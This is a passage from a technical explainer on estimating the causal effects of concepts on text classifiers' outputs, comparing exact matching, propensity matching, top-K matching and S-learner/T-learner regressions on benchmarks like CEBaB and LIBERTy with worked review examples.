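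Another remedy, used by Toker and colleagues, is to allow a match to differ on one other concept when no exact match exists. For a change of gender in the workplace violence task, this raises the number of acceptable combinations from 1 to 16, out of 1,728 with the right gender. If 250 texts with the right gender were spread evenly across those combinations, the expected number of matches would rise from 0.14 to 2.3. Real texts cluster in the common combinations, so a typical nurse is more likely to have a match than under an even spread, and an unusual one is less likely.

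The error from an inexact match depends on which concept differs. Abraham and colleagues measured the average effect of each concept on BERT's predicted ratings. Changing noise from positive to unknown lowered the rating by 0.23 stars, while changing food from negative to positive raised it by 1.90. A match for the lobster review that also praises the quiet would therefore add little error, but one that complains about the food would distort the estimate much more. The one-mismatch rule treats both matches as equally good.

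Toker and colleagues also tried matching on the predictors' probabilities instead of their final labels. They join each text's predicted probabilities for all concepts into one vector. Among the texts with the right value of the target, they choose those whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the original's. This always finds a match and accounts for uncertain labels. For example, if a candidate has a probability of 0.50 for positive noise and 0.45 for unknown, its label is positive, which counts as a full mismatch with the lobster review. But its probabilities are closer to the lobster review's than those of a review that is certainly positive.

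Matching on probability vectors was only slightly better than exact matching with one mismatch allowed. Averaged over LIBERTy's tasks and models, the error distance was 0.44 for probability vectors and 0.45 for exact matching, and order-faithfulness was 0.69 for both. Probability vectors had a lower error distance in disease detection (0.44 against 0.48) and a slightly higher one on CVs (0.47 against 0.46). Matching on them still gives every concept the same weight, regardless of how much it affects the classifier.

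### Matching on the propensity score

Medical researchers face the same shortage when they compare treated and untreated patients, because few pairs agree on age, weight, blood pressure and many other measurements. They often match instead on a single number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a patient with those characteristics would receive the treatment. Among patients with the same score, the treated and untreated groups have, on average, the same mix of the characteristics used to estimate it.

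In the 200 reviews, the treatment is good food and the only other concept is service. The propensity score is 0.8 for a review that praises the service and 0.2 for one that complains about it, so matching on the score is the same as matching on service and gives the correct effect of 2. With a dozen other concepts, the score would still be one number, and matched reviews would not have to agree on every concept.

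Gat and colleagues tested propensity matching on CEBaB, and it did worse than picking a random review with the right value of the target concept. With one match per review, the error distance was 0.70 for propensity matching, 0.66 for random matching and 0.58 for exact matching. Propensity matching also did worse than random matching on L2 distance for each of the five classifiers they explained. Averaging over ten matches improved all three methods but did not change their order. On the tweets, propensity and random matching tied at 0.66.

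Gat and colleagues don't explain the result, but the way they computed the score suggests a reason. They ran the predictor for the target concept on the text itself, which states the concept's value. The lobster review mentions a rude waiter, so the predictor puts the probability of positive service near 0. Every candidate praises the service, so the predicted probability for each is near 1. The score therefore measures how clearly a text praises the service and contains almost no information about the food or the ambiance. In the medical case, this would be like estimating a patient's chance of having had an operation after seeing the scar.

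The candidate with the closest score is then the one to which the predictor gives the lowest probability of positive service, perhaps because its praise is faint or its label is wrong. This review is no more likely than a random one to agree with the original on food and ambiance. A few such reviews would also be the closest matches for almost every complaint about service, which may be why propensity matching did slightly worse than random matching.

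A score computed from the other concepts' labels would avoid this mistake but would still be a poor choice for explaining a single text. Two reviews can have the same score even if one praises the service and complains about the ambiance while the other does the reverse. A classifier that gives more weight to service would rate them differently. These differences cancel over a large group of matched pairs, so the method suits average effects. To explain one review, the match has to resemble it in the concepts that affect the classifier's output.

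## Errors from imperfect matches

In the lobster example, the match put the effect of better service at +0.7 stars, while the human edit put it at +1.0. The classifier's output on the original review plays no part in that gap. Write $m$ for the match and $x'$ for the counterfactual text. The estimate is $f(m) - f(x)$ and the true effect is $f(x') - f(x)$, so

$$\text{error} = [f(m) - f(x)] - [f(x') - f(x)] = f(m) - f(x')$$

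The match scored 4.5 stars and the counterfactual 4.8, so the error is −0.3 whether $f$ gave the original one star or five.

A match therefore needs to get the same output from $f$ as the unobserved counterfactual would. A pizza review can replace a lobster review without error if $f$ would give both the same output. The error also depends on the classifier. If the match is negative about the ambiance and the counterfactual is positive, the error is large for a classifier that responds to ambiance and zero for one that doesn't. Similarity to the original text helps only because the counterfactual keeps everything the concept change doesn't affect, including the diner's vocabulary and tendency to write long reviews.

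### Where the error comes from

Let $\mu(v)$ be the average output of $f$ over all texts whose concepts truly have the values $v$. Let $r(t)$ be the amount by which the output on a text $t$ departs from the average for its concept values. Then

$$f(m) - f(x') = [\mu(v_m) - \mu(v_{x'})] + [r(m) - r(x')]$$

The second bracket contains the remaining differences between the texts, such as style, length and detail. Suppose reviews that praise the food, service and ambiance without mentioning noise average 4.6 stars. The counterfactual scores 0.2 above that average, perhaps because it calls the lobster "excellent", and the match scores 0.1 below the average. The error is −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3.

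The first bracket is zero when the match has the same true concept values as the counterfactual. It isn't zero if the pool had no exact match and the analyst accepted an approximate one, or if a wrong label hid a mismatch.

These errors can offset each other. If the match for the lobster review also praised the quiet, and this raised $f$'s prediction by 0.23 stars, as it did BERT's, the match would score about 4.73 and the error would shrink from −0.3 to −0.07. The estimate would be better even though the match had the wrong concept values, so one accurate estimate is weak evidence of a good match.

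### What cancels in an average

Text differences that remain after matching often cancel in an average effect. If writing style is unrelated to the target concept, some matches score too high and others too low, and the mean error approaches zero over many reviews. Gat and colleagues make this argument for style, syntax and length, and it holds even if $f$ responds strongly to them. They add that it can fail when the pool of candidates is small. Suppose $f$ gives long reviews lower scores and the only two candidates with the right concept values are both long. Every original matched to those candidates then gets the same error, so averaging over more originals does not remove it.

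The differences also fail to cancel when they are related to the target. Suppose long-winded diners complain more, so 60% of complaining reviews and 20% of praising ones are long, and $f$ takes half a star off any long review. If a complaint turned into praise, the diner would still be long-winded, so 60% of the counterfactuals are long. Only 20% of the matches are long, so the matches score 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 stars too high on average. Length is then an unlabeled confounder, and a larger pool does not help. If diners instead write more *because* they are complaining, length is a mediator, so the counterfactuals would be shorter too and there would be no error.

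Mismatches that the analyst knowingly accepts also tend to bias the estimate in one direction. In the table of 200 reviews, few reviews combine bad food with good service. If 20 of the 100 good-food reviews praised the service but were matched to bad-food reviews that complained about it, the average estimate would be 2.2 stars when the true effect is 2. Good matches are scarce because the concepts are correlated, so accepting mismatches restores part of the confounding that matching should remove.

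This cancelling doesn't make the explanation of a single text more accurate. The benchmarks average the distances between estimates and reference effects, so an estimate that is one star too high and another that is one star too low count as two errors.

### Wrong concept labels

Errors from wrong labels don't average out, even in a large sample. Matching the 200 reviews on service gave the correct effect of 2 because the service labels were right. Suppose instead that a concept predictor supplies those labels and is right 90% of the time, regardless of food quality.

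Of the 100 bad-food reviews, 20 praise the service and 80 complain about it. The predictor labels 26 of them as praising the service, 18 correctly and 8 incorrectly. Of the 100 good-food reviews, 80 praise the service and 20 complain about it. The predictor labels 74 of these as praising the service, 72 correctly and 2 incorrectly.

| Predicted service | Bad-food reviews | Truly good service | Good-food reviews | Truly good service |
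|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 26 | 18 (69%) | 74 | 72 (97%) |
| Bad | 74 | 2 (3%) | 26 | 8 (31%) |

Each bad-food review gets a good-food match with the same predicted label. A good-food review scores 3, plus 1 if the service was good. The matches for the 26 reviews in the first row therefore average 3 + 72/74 = 3.973, and those for the 74 in the second row average 3 + 8/26 = 3.308. Over all 100 reviews the matches average

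$$\frac{26 \times 3.973 + 74 \times 3.308}{100} = 3.48$$

The bad-food reviews average 1.2, so the estimate is 3.48 − 1.2 = 2.28. Matching reduces the bias from 0.6 to 0.28, so labels that are 90% accurate remove only about half of the confounding.

This happens because good service is rare among the bad-food reviews. A 10% error rate on the 80 complaints about service produces eight false labels of praise, alongside only 18 true ones. Originals and matches with the same label still differ in the service they describe, and in both rows of the table the matches are 28 percentage points more likely to praise it.

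Toker and colleagues trained one concept predictor for each LIBERTy task on the 500 texts reserved for the estimators. The predictors were 96% accurate for workplace violence, 94.4% for CVs and 90.1% for disease detection. In the invented example, these accuracies would leave biases of 0.13, 0.18 and 0.28 stars, respectively. Predictors may be less accurate on texts from other sources, because the simulated texts often state a concept outright. In one published interview, the nurse gives his gender, age and race when asked.

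Exact matching uses many labels at once. For workplace violence, it compares six concepts across two texts, which takes twelve labels per pair. If each label were independently right 96% of the time, all twelve would be right for about 61% of pairs. For disease detection, with labels right 90.1% of the time, the share would be about 29%.

The bias depends on which reviews the predictor mislabels, as well as on how many. Suppose the predictor again makes 20 mistakes in 200 reviews, but all of them come from a halo effect, in which the tone of the food remarks influences the service label. It labels ten of the 20 reviews with bad food and good service as complaints about the service, and ten of the 20 with good food and bad service as praise. Ten bad-food reviews then carry the label "good service". Of the 90 good-food reviews with that label, 80 actually praise the service, so the matches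 score 3.89 on average. The other 90 bad-food reviews are matched to good-food reviews that all actually complain about the service, and these score 3. The estimate is (10 × 3.89 + 90 × 3) / 100 − 1.2 = 1.89, which is now too low, although the predictor's accuracy is the same.

Errors in the target's label bias the estimate towards zero. If a tenth of the candidates labelled "good food" actually complain about the food, a tenth of the matches show no change in the target, and an effect of 2 becomes 1.8. Gat and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the pool has correct labels for the target.

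These biases limit a theorem. Gat and colleagues prove that a method using approximated counterfactuals ranks average effects correctly for any causal graph. They define an approximated counterfactual as a text for which the classifier's output equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error with mean zero. Matching meets this definition only if wrong labels and unlabelled confounding concepts leave no bias. In the example, matching would rank a concept with a true effect of 2.1 and no confounding below food, whose true effect is 2 but whose estimate is 2.28.

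### Pool size and the number of matching variables

Matches get closer as the pool grows, at a rate that depends on the number of matching variables. Abadie and Imbens (2006) derived this rate in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* for the general problem of matching each treated unit to the most similar untreated units, and vice versa.

With $N$ units and $k$ continuous matching variables, the distance from a unit to its closest match shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$, which is slower when there are more variables. If the outcome changes smoothly with the variables, the matching bias in a given sample is at most of the same order as this distance. Random error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ regardless of $k$.

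| Continuous matching variables | Pool growth that halves the distance to the match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 times |
| 6 | 64 times |
| 12 | 4,096 times |

Halving the random error takes four times as many units, regardless of the number of variables. With three or more variables, the bias can therefore shrink more slowly than the random error, and a confidence interval that ignores the bias then narrows around the wrong number. The bias partly averages out over repeated samples, but with $k$ variables its expected value generally shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/k}$, which is still slower than the random error when there are five or more variables.

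Abadie and Imbens (2004) set out the conditions in an earlier version of the paper. Applied to texts, they amount to the following:

- No unlabelled factor may affect both the target concept and the output once the matching variables are fixed.
- Every combination of the matching variables must have a real chance of occurring with either value of the target.
- The variables must fill a bounded region without gaps, and the average output must not jump as they change.
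- Each unit gets a fixed number of matches, and the same unit can serve as a match many times.

Concept labels are discrete, so the table doesn't apply to them directly. Abadie and Imbens note that discrete variables do not affect the large-sample result, because a large enough sample contains exact matches for every combination of values. They add that in small samples, matches on discrete variables may also be inexact and may cause the same kind of bias. Most uses of exact concept matching, including the one in LIBERTy, have samples small enough for this to be a concern.

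The rate matters more for matching by predicted probabilities. In disease detection, each of the six other concepts has three values whose probabilities sum to one, which leaves twelve free numbers. According to the table, halving the distance to the match would take about 4,000 times as many texts. Real predictors put most of their probabilities near 0 or 1, so the vectors cluster instead of filling a twelve-dimensional region. The figure therefore shows a risk but doesn't predict how many texts are needed. The bias that remains is one reason to follow matching with a regression, as Abadie and Imbens (2002) do in *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*.

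### Error bars

Even an unbiased average needs an error bar, and matching complicates it by reusing the same texts as matches. In the 200 reviews, the 80 good-food reviews with good service are matched to only 20 bad-food reviews with good service. If the reuse is even, each of those 20 counts once for itself and four times as a match, for a weight of 5, while each of the 80 bad-food reviews with bad service has a weight of 1.25.

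These weights remove the confounding, since 20 × 5 and 80 × 1.25 both equal 100, so half of the weighted bad-food group praises the service and half complains about it. But they make the estimate depend heavily on the 20 texts with weight 5. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. Here that is 200² / 625 = 64, so the 100 bad-food reviews carry as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

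The bootstrap is a common way to get an error bar. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and repeats the whole estimation. After many repetitions, the spread of the results serves as the standard error. In 2008 Abadie and Imbens proved that this is not valid in general for matching with a fixed number of matches, even with a single continuous matching variable, where bias is not an obstacle. A resample leaves out about 37% of the units and repeats others, which changes how often each unit serves as a match, and the variance depends on that frequency.

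The bootstrap's problem concerns closest matches on continuous variables, such as predicted probabilities. Exact matching that averages every text with the right labels gives a weighted mean of group averages, so the bootstrap should work for it unless some groups are tiny. For closest matches, Abadie and Imbens's 2006 paper gives a variance formula that allows outcomes to vary among units with the same matching variables. A classifier has no randomness of its own, but its outputs vary among texts with the same concept values because the texts differ in other ways, and the formula treats this variation as noise.

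### Averaging over several matches

If one match is noisy, the obvious remedy is to use more of them. Top-K matching takes the $K$ best matches, runs $f$ on each and averages the outputs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(m_i) - f(x)$$

Exact matching draws at random among texts with the right labels, and averaging over several matches reduces its error only up to a limit. Suppose the remaining text differences are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in the matches and in the counterfactual. The error with $K$ matches then has variance $\sigma^2/K + \sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks the first term, which comes from the matches, but not the second, which comes from the single counterfactual. Compared with one match, ten matches cut the typical error by 26%, and infinitely many would cut it by 29%.

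Gat and colleagues compared one match with ten on CEBaB, averaging the error distance over five classifiers:

| Method | One match or rewrite | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Exact matching | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Exact matching improved by about 16%, less than the ceiling allows. Averaging doesn't remove errors from wrong labels, and many reviews probably had fewer than ten exact matches to average. Rewriting improved least, probably because a rewrite keeps most of the original's wording, leaving less noise to remove.

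Ten random matches gave a lower error than one exact match, 0.54 against 0.58. This held for all five classifiers on L2 and cosine distance, but one exact match was slightly better for two of them on the difference of norms. Random matches agree with the original only by chance, yet on this benchmark the noise from using a single review added more error than the mismatched concepts did.

The other concepts still matter. For an average effect, random matching reproduces the difference in means, however many matches it uses.

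On the tweet data, one exact match had a smaller L2 distance than ten random matches (0.73 versus 0.76) for the classifier that responded more strongly to the writer's age, gender and job. For the other classifier, ten random matches had the smaller distance (0.46 versus 0.54). A mismatch presumably adds more error when the classifier relies on the writer's profile.

More matches are not always better when the method ranks its candidates, because each further match is a worse one. Take an invented case in which the best match is 0.01 stars too high on average, the second 0.02, the third 0.03 and so on, and each has random noise of 0.65 stars:

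| K | Random error | Bias | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise. It excludes variation specific to the individual counterfactual. As more matches are averaged, the combined error falls while noise dominates and rises once bias dominates.

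Gat and colleagues found a curve of this shape when they plotted the L2 distance against $K$ for a DistilBERT classifier, using their own matching method, which learns a similarity measure. The error fell until about $K = 20$ and then rose, and at about $K = 100$ it was back at the level of a single match. For the less selective methods they plotted, the error rose less steeply after its minimum. These results cover only concept changes with more than 250 candidates, so the best 20 were less than 8% of the pool. With a smaller pool, the twentieth match is relatively worse and the best $K$ is probably lower.

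Gat and colleagues chose $K = 10$ matches arbitrarily for their main comparison and acknowledge that 20 would have suited their method better. Toker and colleagues used three matches. Extra matches add little computation, because the analyst can run $f$ once over the whole pool and store the outputs. Gat and colleagues measured the same search time for 1, 10 and 100 matches.

### Checking the matches

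An organisation that applies matching to its own classifier has no reference effects, so it can't compute an error distance, but it can still look for each kind of error.

Before estimating effects, analysts should count the candidates in each cell (combination of concept values) that an original needs, the originals that have no match, and how often each candidate is used as a match. Dropping the unmatched originals changes the population. In the earlier example, good food adds three stars to the half of reviews that praise the service and one star to the rest, so the average effect is 2. If 60% of the reviews that praise the service have no match and are dropped, the average over the remaining reviews is (0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.7 = 1.57, even though each remaining estimate is correct. A report should state which texts its average covers.

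**Balance of the other concepts.** A balance check compares how often each of the other concepts takes each value among the originals and among their matches, using labels that the matching did not use. In the example with 90% accuracy, 26% of the bad-food reviews and 26% of their matches have the predicted label "good service", so the predicted labels look perfectly balanced. A person reading the reviews would find good service in 20% of the originals and 48% of the matches. That gap of 28 percentage points, multiplied by the one star that service is worth, accounts for the whole bias. Reading a hundred matched pairs takes little time and also makes it possible to compare features that have no label, such as length. Mediators are an exception when the goal is the total effect, because they should then differ between the originals and the matches.

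A placebo test matches each text to another that has the same values of the target concept and the other concepts. The true effect is then zero, so any difference $f(m) - f(x)$ is error. If the placebo estimates for single reviews typically lie within 0.7 stars of zero, an estimated effect of 0.7 stars on one review is little evidence of a real effect. The test can also help to choose $K$ for a method that ranks its candidates, by trying several values and keeping the one with the smallest placebo error.

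The placebo measures noise but detects almost no confounding. Both texts come from the same food group, so wrong service labels affect them equally and the average comes out near zero even when the real estimate is 2.28. A variant can detect this bias by using the same pairs to estimate the food effect on a simple rule whose behaviour is known in advance. A rule that gives one star for praise of the service and ignores everything else has a true food effect of zero when service is a confounding concept, but its estimated effect on the pairs in the example would be 0.28.

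Repeating the estimate with 1, 3, 10 and 30 matches, for example, shows how sensitive it is to $K$. If an average effect fluctuates and then settles as $K$ grows, the estimates at small $K$ were noisy. A steady drift suggests that the worse matches are adding bias, which makes the estimates at smaller $K$ more credible. If two concepts swap ranks as $K$ changes, their effects are too close for the matches to separate. An estimate can be stable across $K$ even when some labels are wrong. In the invented example, labels that are 90% accurate give an average estimate of 2.28 for every $K$.

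## Regression on concept labels

Matching requires a text with a particular combination of concept values, and a pool of real texts often lacks one. Regression does not need such a text because it estimates how much each concept value adds to the classifier's output and sums those amounts for any combination.

The regression method researchers have tried on classifiers is the S-learner. In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) chose the letter S because a single model predicts the outcome from the treatment and all the other variables together. The idea is older than the name, and *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces it to marketing research and to epidemiology, where people call it g-computation.

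### Switching a label

Abraham and colleagues adapted the S-learner to classifiers as follows:

1. Take a set of texts with concept labels and run $f$ on each.
2. Fit a logistic regression $g$ that predicts the output of $f$ from the labels alone.
3. Use concept predictors to label the text that needs explaining.
4. Switch the target concept to its new value, leave the other labels alone, and subtract the two predictions.

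Write $v$ for a text's labels, coded as a list of zeros and ones with an entry for each value of each concept. Then

$$g(v) = \mathrm{softmax}(a + Bv), \qquad \text{estimate} = g(v_{C \to c'}) - g(v)$$

$a$ holds one intercept per class, $B$ holds the coefficients, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. Fitting sets $a$ and $B$ to make $g(v)$ as close as possible to the output of $f$ across the training texts.

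Each value of a concept needs its own entry because the steps between values are unequal. In Abraham and colleagues' measurements, changing service from negative to unknown raised BERT's rating by 0.89 stars on average, while changing it from unknown to positive raised the rating by 0.45. Coding the three values as −1, 0 and 1 would force both steps to be the same size.

Suppose reviews with the same labels as "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" average 3.7 stars, and reviews whose labels differ only in that the service is praised average 4.6. The S-learner's estimate for better service is then +0.9. The reference effect in the earlier example was +1.0, and the match gave +0.7.

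The S-learner comes closer here because its error depends on the original text rather than on a match. As before, let $r(t)$ be the output on a text $t$ minus the average output for its concept values. If $g$ reproduces those averages exactly, the S-learner's error is $r(x) - r(x')$, here 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, while a match's error is $r(m) - r(x')$. The original and the counterfactual have the same author, while a match has a different one, so $r(x)$ is probably closer than $r(m)$ to $r(x')$.

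Suppose that $g$ gives the correct averages, all departures have standard deviation $\sigma$, those of $x$ and $x'$ have correlation $\rho$, and those of matches are independent. Then the S-learner's error has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and the error from averaging over $K$ matches has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/K)$. The S-learner therefore has lower error variance than a single match whenever $\rho$ is positive, and lower than any number of matches once $\rho$ exceeds one half.

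Regression can estimate concept effects correctly from little data if the effects add up. For CEBaB's four concepts, it needs one intercept and eight coefficients per rating, while exact matching needs texts for up to 81 combinations of labels. In the table of 200 reviews, a linear regression of the score on food and service gives effects of exactly 2 for food and 1 for service. It gives the same answer if we delete the 20 reviews with bad food and good service. Without those reviews, exact matching can't estimate the effect of food for the 80 reviews that praise both, because it has nothing to pair them with.

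The S-learner has the same problems with labels as matching. If a predictor labels service correctly 90% of the time, regression on its labels gives an estimated food effect of 2.28 stars, the same as matching. As with matching, if service is a mediator, the analyst should leave it out of the regression, which then gives the correct total effect of 2.6 stars.

### One regression or one per value

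The alternative is to fit a separate regression for each value of the target concept. Künzel and colleagues call this the T-learner, for "two", since a treatment usually has two values. Write $u$ for the labels of the other concepts and $g_c$ for a regression fitted only to texts in which the target has value $c$. Then

$$\text{estimate} = g_{c'}(u) - g_c(u)$$

Explaining all four concepts in CEBaB would take twelve such regressions, some of them on few texts. About 14% of the texts with noise labels praise the noise level, which would be roughly 250 of the 1,755 texts in the exclusive training set.

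The S-learner uses all the texts at once, but it treats the target concept like any other input. Some machine-learning software shrinks regression coefficients towards zero by default to avoid fitting noise, which distorts small effects. A lasso penalty, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient. If that amount is 0.2 stars, an effect of 2 becomes 1.8 and an effect of 0.15 becomes exactly 0, which would lead an auditor to conclude that the classifier ignores the concept.

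A ridge penalty, the default in the software that Wu and colleagues used, shrinks rare concept values the most. In a linear regression on $n$ texts, if a fraction $p$ of them have the value and it is unrelated to the other concepts, its coefficient shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{n\,p(1-p) + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With 200 texts and $\lambda = 10$, a value found in half the texts keeps 83% of its effect, and one found in 5% keeps 49%. A common value worth 1.2 stars would come out at 1.0 and a rare one worth 1.8 at 0.9, which reverses their order. A weaker penalty or more texts would make this distortion smaller.

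Künzel and colleagues note that random forests, which average many decision trees, can also ignore a treatment by never splitting on it. Whether this happens depends on the size of the effect. In one of their simulations, the treatment strongly predicted the outcome and 97.5% of the trees split on it first, after which the S-learner and the T-learner were the same. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) still lists ignoring the treatment as the S-learner's limitation and fitting separate regressions as the improvement.

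The T-learner can't drop the target in this way because it estimates the effect as the difference between two models, and no penalty acts on that difference. But the two regressions make independent errors, so the estimated effect may be nonzero where none exists. In Künzel and colleagues' simulations, the S-learner did well when the effect was zero for many individuals, and the T-learner did well when the effect was complicated and the two groups had little in common.

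The choice between an S-learner and a T-learner hardly matters with enough data. On a voting experiment with about 229,000 people, the two methods' estimates had a correlation of 0.99. When Künzel and colleagues simulated smaller samples from the same experiment, the S-learner performed better than the T-learner. A dataset of a few hundred labelled texts is closer to those smaller samples.

### When concepts don't add up

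In an earlier example, good food added three stars if the review praised the service and one star if it did not. A classifier that behaves this way follows a new rule:

score = 1 + food + 2·food·service

With 50 reviews of each kind, an additive regression gives the following:

| Food | Service | Score | Additive regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 4 | 3.5 |
| Good | Bad | 2 | 2.5 |
| Bad | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
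| Bad | Bad | 1 | 0.5 |

The regression estimates the effect of food as 2 stars for every review. That is the correct average, but it is off by one star for each of the 200 reviews, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

The additive regression gets even the average right only because the data are balanced. Suppose instead that 150 reviews praise the service, half of them with good food, and that 50 complain about it, only five of them with good food. The average effect is (150 × 3 + 50 × 1) / 200 = 2.5 stars. The additive regression gives 2.79, because it gives more weight to groups in which good and bad food are about equally common.

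Empty cells make this worse. If no reviews describe bad food and good service, the regression could still predict their score correctly under the original rule. Under the new rule, the other three cells have scores of 4, 2 and 1, so the regression would predict 3 for the missing cell, where the true score is 1. It would then estimate the effect of food as one star for reviews that praise the service, when the true effect is three, and the remaining data would not reveal the mistake.

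Letting the effect vary with the other concepts fixes this problem. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025) recommends adding interaction terms to a linear S-learner or using a nonlinear model. In the example, adding a food × service term makes the fit exact. The T-learner is also exact, because it fits 2 + 2·service to the good-food reviews and a constant 1 to the others. But the number of interaction terms grows quickly. With all pairwise interactions, a CEBaB regression has 33 coefficients per rating instead of 9. LIBERTy's disease detection task has seven concepts with three values each, so it would need 99 coefficients per class, with only 500 texts to fit them.

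A logistic regression without interaction terms gives effects that vary from text to text, but the softmax function determines the pattern. With two classes, a concept that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 95% only to 99%. Effects are therefore small where the classifier is already nearly certain. This is reasonable for many classifiers, but the regression can't represent the rule above, where food matters most in the reviews with the highest scores.

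### Results on CEBaB

Exact matching did best overall in Abraham and colleagues' comparison. The S-learner and a concept erasure method were the only others to lead on any distance. Wu and colleagues reprint the scores for four classifiers that predict one of five star ratings:

| Classifier | L2, S-learner | L2, exact matching | Cosine, S-learner | Cosine, exact matching | Norm difference, S-learner | Norm difference, exact matching |
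|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The S-learner has the lower L2 distance for every classifier, which fits the argument that it avoids the noise of a single match. But both methods average 0.62 over all twelve comparisons, because the S-learner estimates the size of effects less accurately.

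Averaging may explain that too. Suppose better service moves half of the three-star reviews to four stars and the other half to five, each with certainty. Every reference effect then has length 1.41. The regression's estimate is −1 for three stars and +0.5 each for four and five stars, so its length is 1.22, which is too short for every review. A match is a real review with a definite rating, so its estimate has the right length even when that rating is wrong.

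Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on counterfactual texts improves the S-learner. They added either pairs of real reviews that differ in one concept label or pairs of human edits. For BERT, the L2 distance was 0.74 without pairs, 0.74 with the real reviews and 0.73 with the human edits. For the other three classifiers, it changed by at most 0.01.

The regression cannot use the link between the two texts of a pair, because each text enters as a separate row of labels with an output. Suppose two diners' reviews have the same labels, and better service raises one review from two stars to five and the other from three to four. The regression fits averages of 2.5 stars before the change and 4.5 after, so it predicts a gain of 2 for both diners. The fit would be identical if we swapped the two edited reviews.

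Human edits can still improve estimates of average effects, because an editor changes one concept at a time and so breaks up correlations between concepts. But the regression had already adjusted for all four labelled concepts. The edited pairs could add information about how the effect varies among reviews with the same labels. Only a model that reads the text, such as a causal proxy model, can use that information.

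The S-learner has not had a comparable test on newer data. Toker and colleagues compared eight methods on LIBERTy, but none was a regression on concept labels.

### Concepts without labels

A regression can adjust only for the concepts in it. If nobody had labelled service in the table of 200 reviews, a regression on food alone would give 2.6, the difference in means. In general, the coefficients absorb whatever part of the missing concepts the labelled ones can predict. With $C_{ob}$ for the table of labelled concepts, $C_{un}$ for the unlabelled ones and $\beta$ for their true coefficients, least squares gives

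$$\hat\beta_{ob} = \beta_{ob} + (C_{ob}^\top C_{ob})^{-1} C_{ob}^\top C_{un}\,\beta_{un}$$

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, tried to remove this bias by taking the missing information from the text itself. MCCE stands for "Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer". It first turns each text into a list of numbers $H$, the hidden state of a language model. It then removes from $H$ everything that a linear combination of the labelled concepts can predict:

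$$C_{pseudo} = (I - P)H, \qquad P = C_{ob}(C_{ob}^\top C_{ob})^{-1}C_{ob}^\top$$

The columns of $C_{pseudo}$ are the pseudo-concepts. They are orthogonal to the labelled concepts, meaning that they have no linear relationship with them in the training data. A linear model then predicts the output of $f$ from both sets:

$$f(x) \approx C_{ob}\,\beta_{ob} + C_{pseudo}\,\beta_{pseudo}$$

To estimate an effect, Gao and Chen switch a label, compute the model's new prediction and subtract $f(x)$.

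Orthogonality prevents this model from correcting the coefficients of the labelled concepts. In least squares, adding columns that are orthogonal to the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients exactly as they were. Take the best possible case in the 200 reviews, where $H$ is the true service label. The part of service that food can't predict is +0.2 for good food with good service, −0.8 for good food with bad service, +0.8 for bad food with good service and −0.2 for bad food with bad service. The fitted model is

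score = 1.2 + 2.6·food + 1·(leftover service)

This reproduces all 200 scores exactly, but the coefficient of food is still 2.6. The projection removes the part of service that is correlated with food, and that part causes the confounding.

The analyst can correct the estimate by also recomputing the leftover part after switching the food label. The leftover part then changes by 0.6 in the other direction, and the estimate becomes 2. This amounts to an ordinary regression on food and $H$ together. It works here because $H$ contains only service. A language model's hidden state also encodes the food quality, so the regression could not determine how much of the output is due to the food label. The formula that Gao and Chen print for a single text works only if there are as many pseudo-concepts as label entries, so it is unclear which calculation they ran.

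They tested the method on CEBaB by withholding one or two of the four concepts, in every combination, and averaging the results. These are the L2 distances:

| Classifier | S-learner, one withheld | MCCE, one withheld | S-learner, two withheld | MCCE, two withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| RoBERTa | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

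MCCE performed about as well as a causal proxy model, which needs counterfactual pairs for training. Gao and Chen's distances are not comparable with the earlier ones. Exact matching had a distance of 1.52 for BERT, but the L2 distance between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 1.41, so they must have measured outputs on another scale, probably before the softmax. Some of the printed numbers also look unreliable, because with one concept withheld, three of the four methods have the same cosine distances for Llama 3 as for RoBERTa.

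Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from missing concepts. Another possible explanation is that their S-learner subtracts $f(x)$ from the regression's prediction, while Abraham and colleagues and Wu and colleagues subtract one prediction from another. When service has no label, the regression predicts 1.2 for any bad-food review. Subtracting the actual scores of the good-food reviews from this gives estimated effects of −2.8 when the service was good and −1.8 when it was bad. The true effect is −2, so the average error is 0.68 stars.

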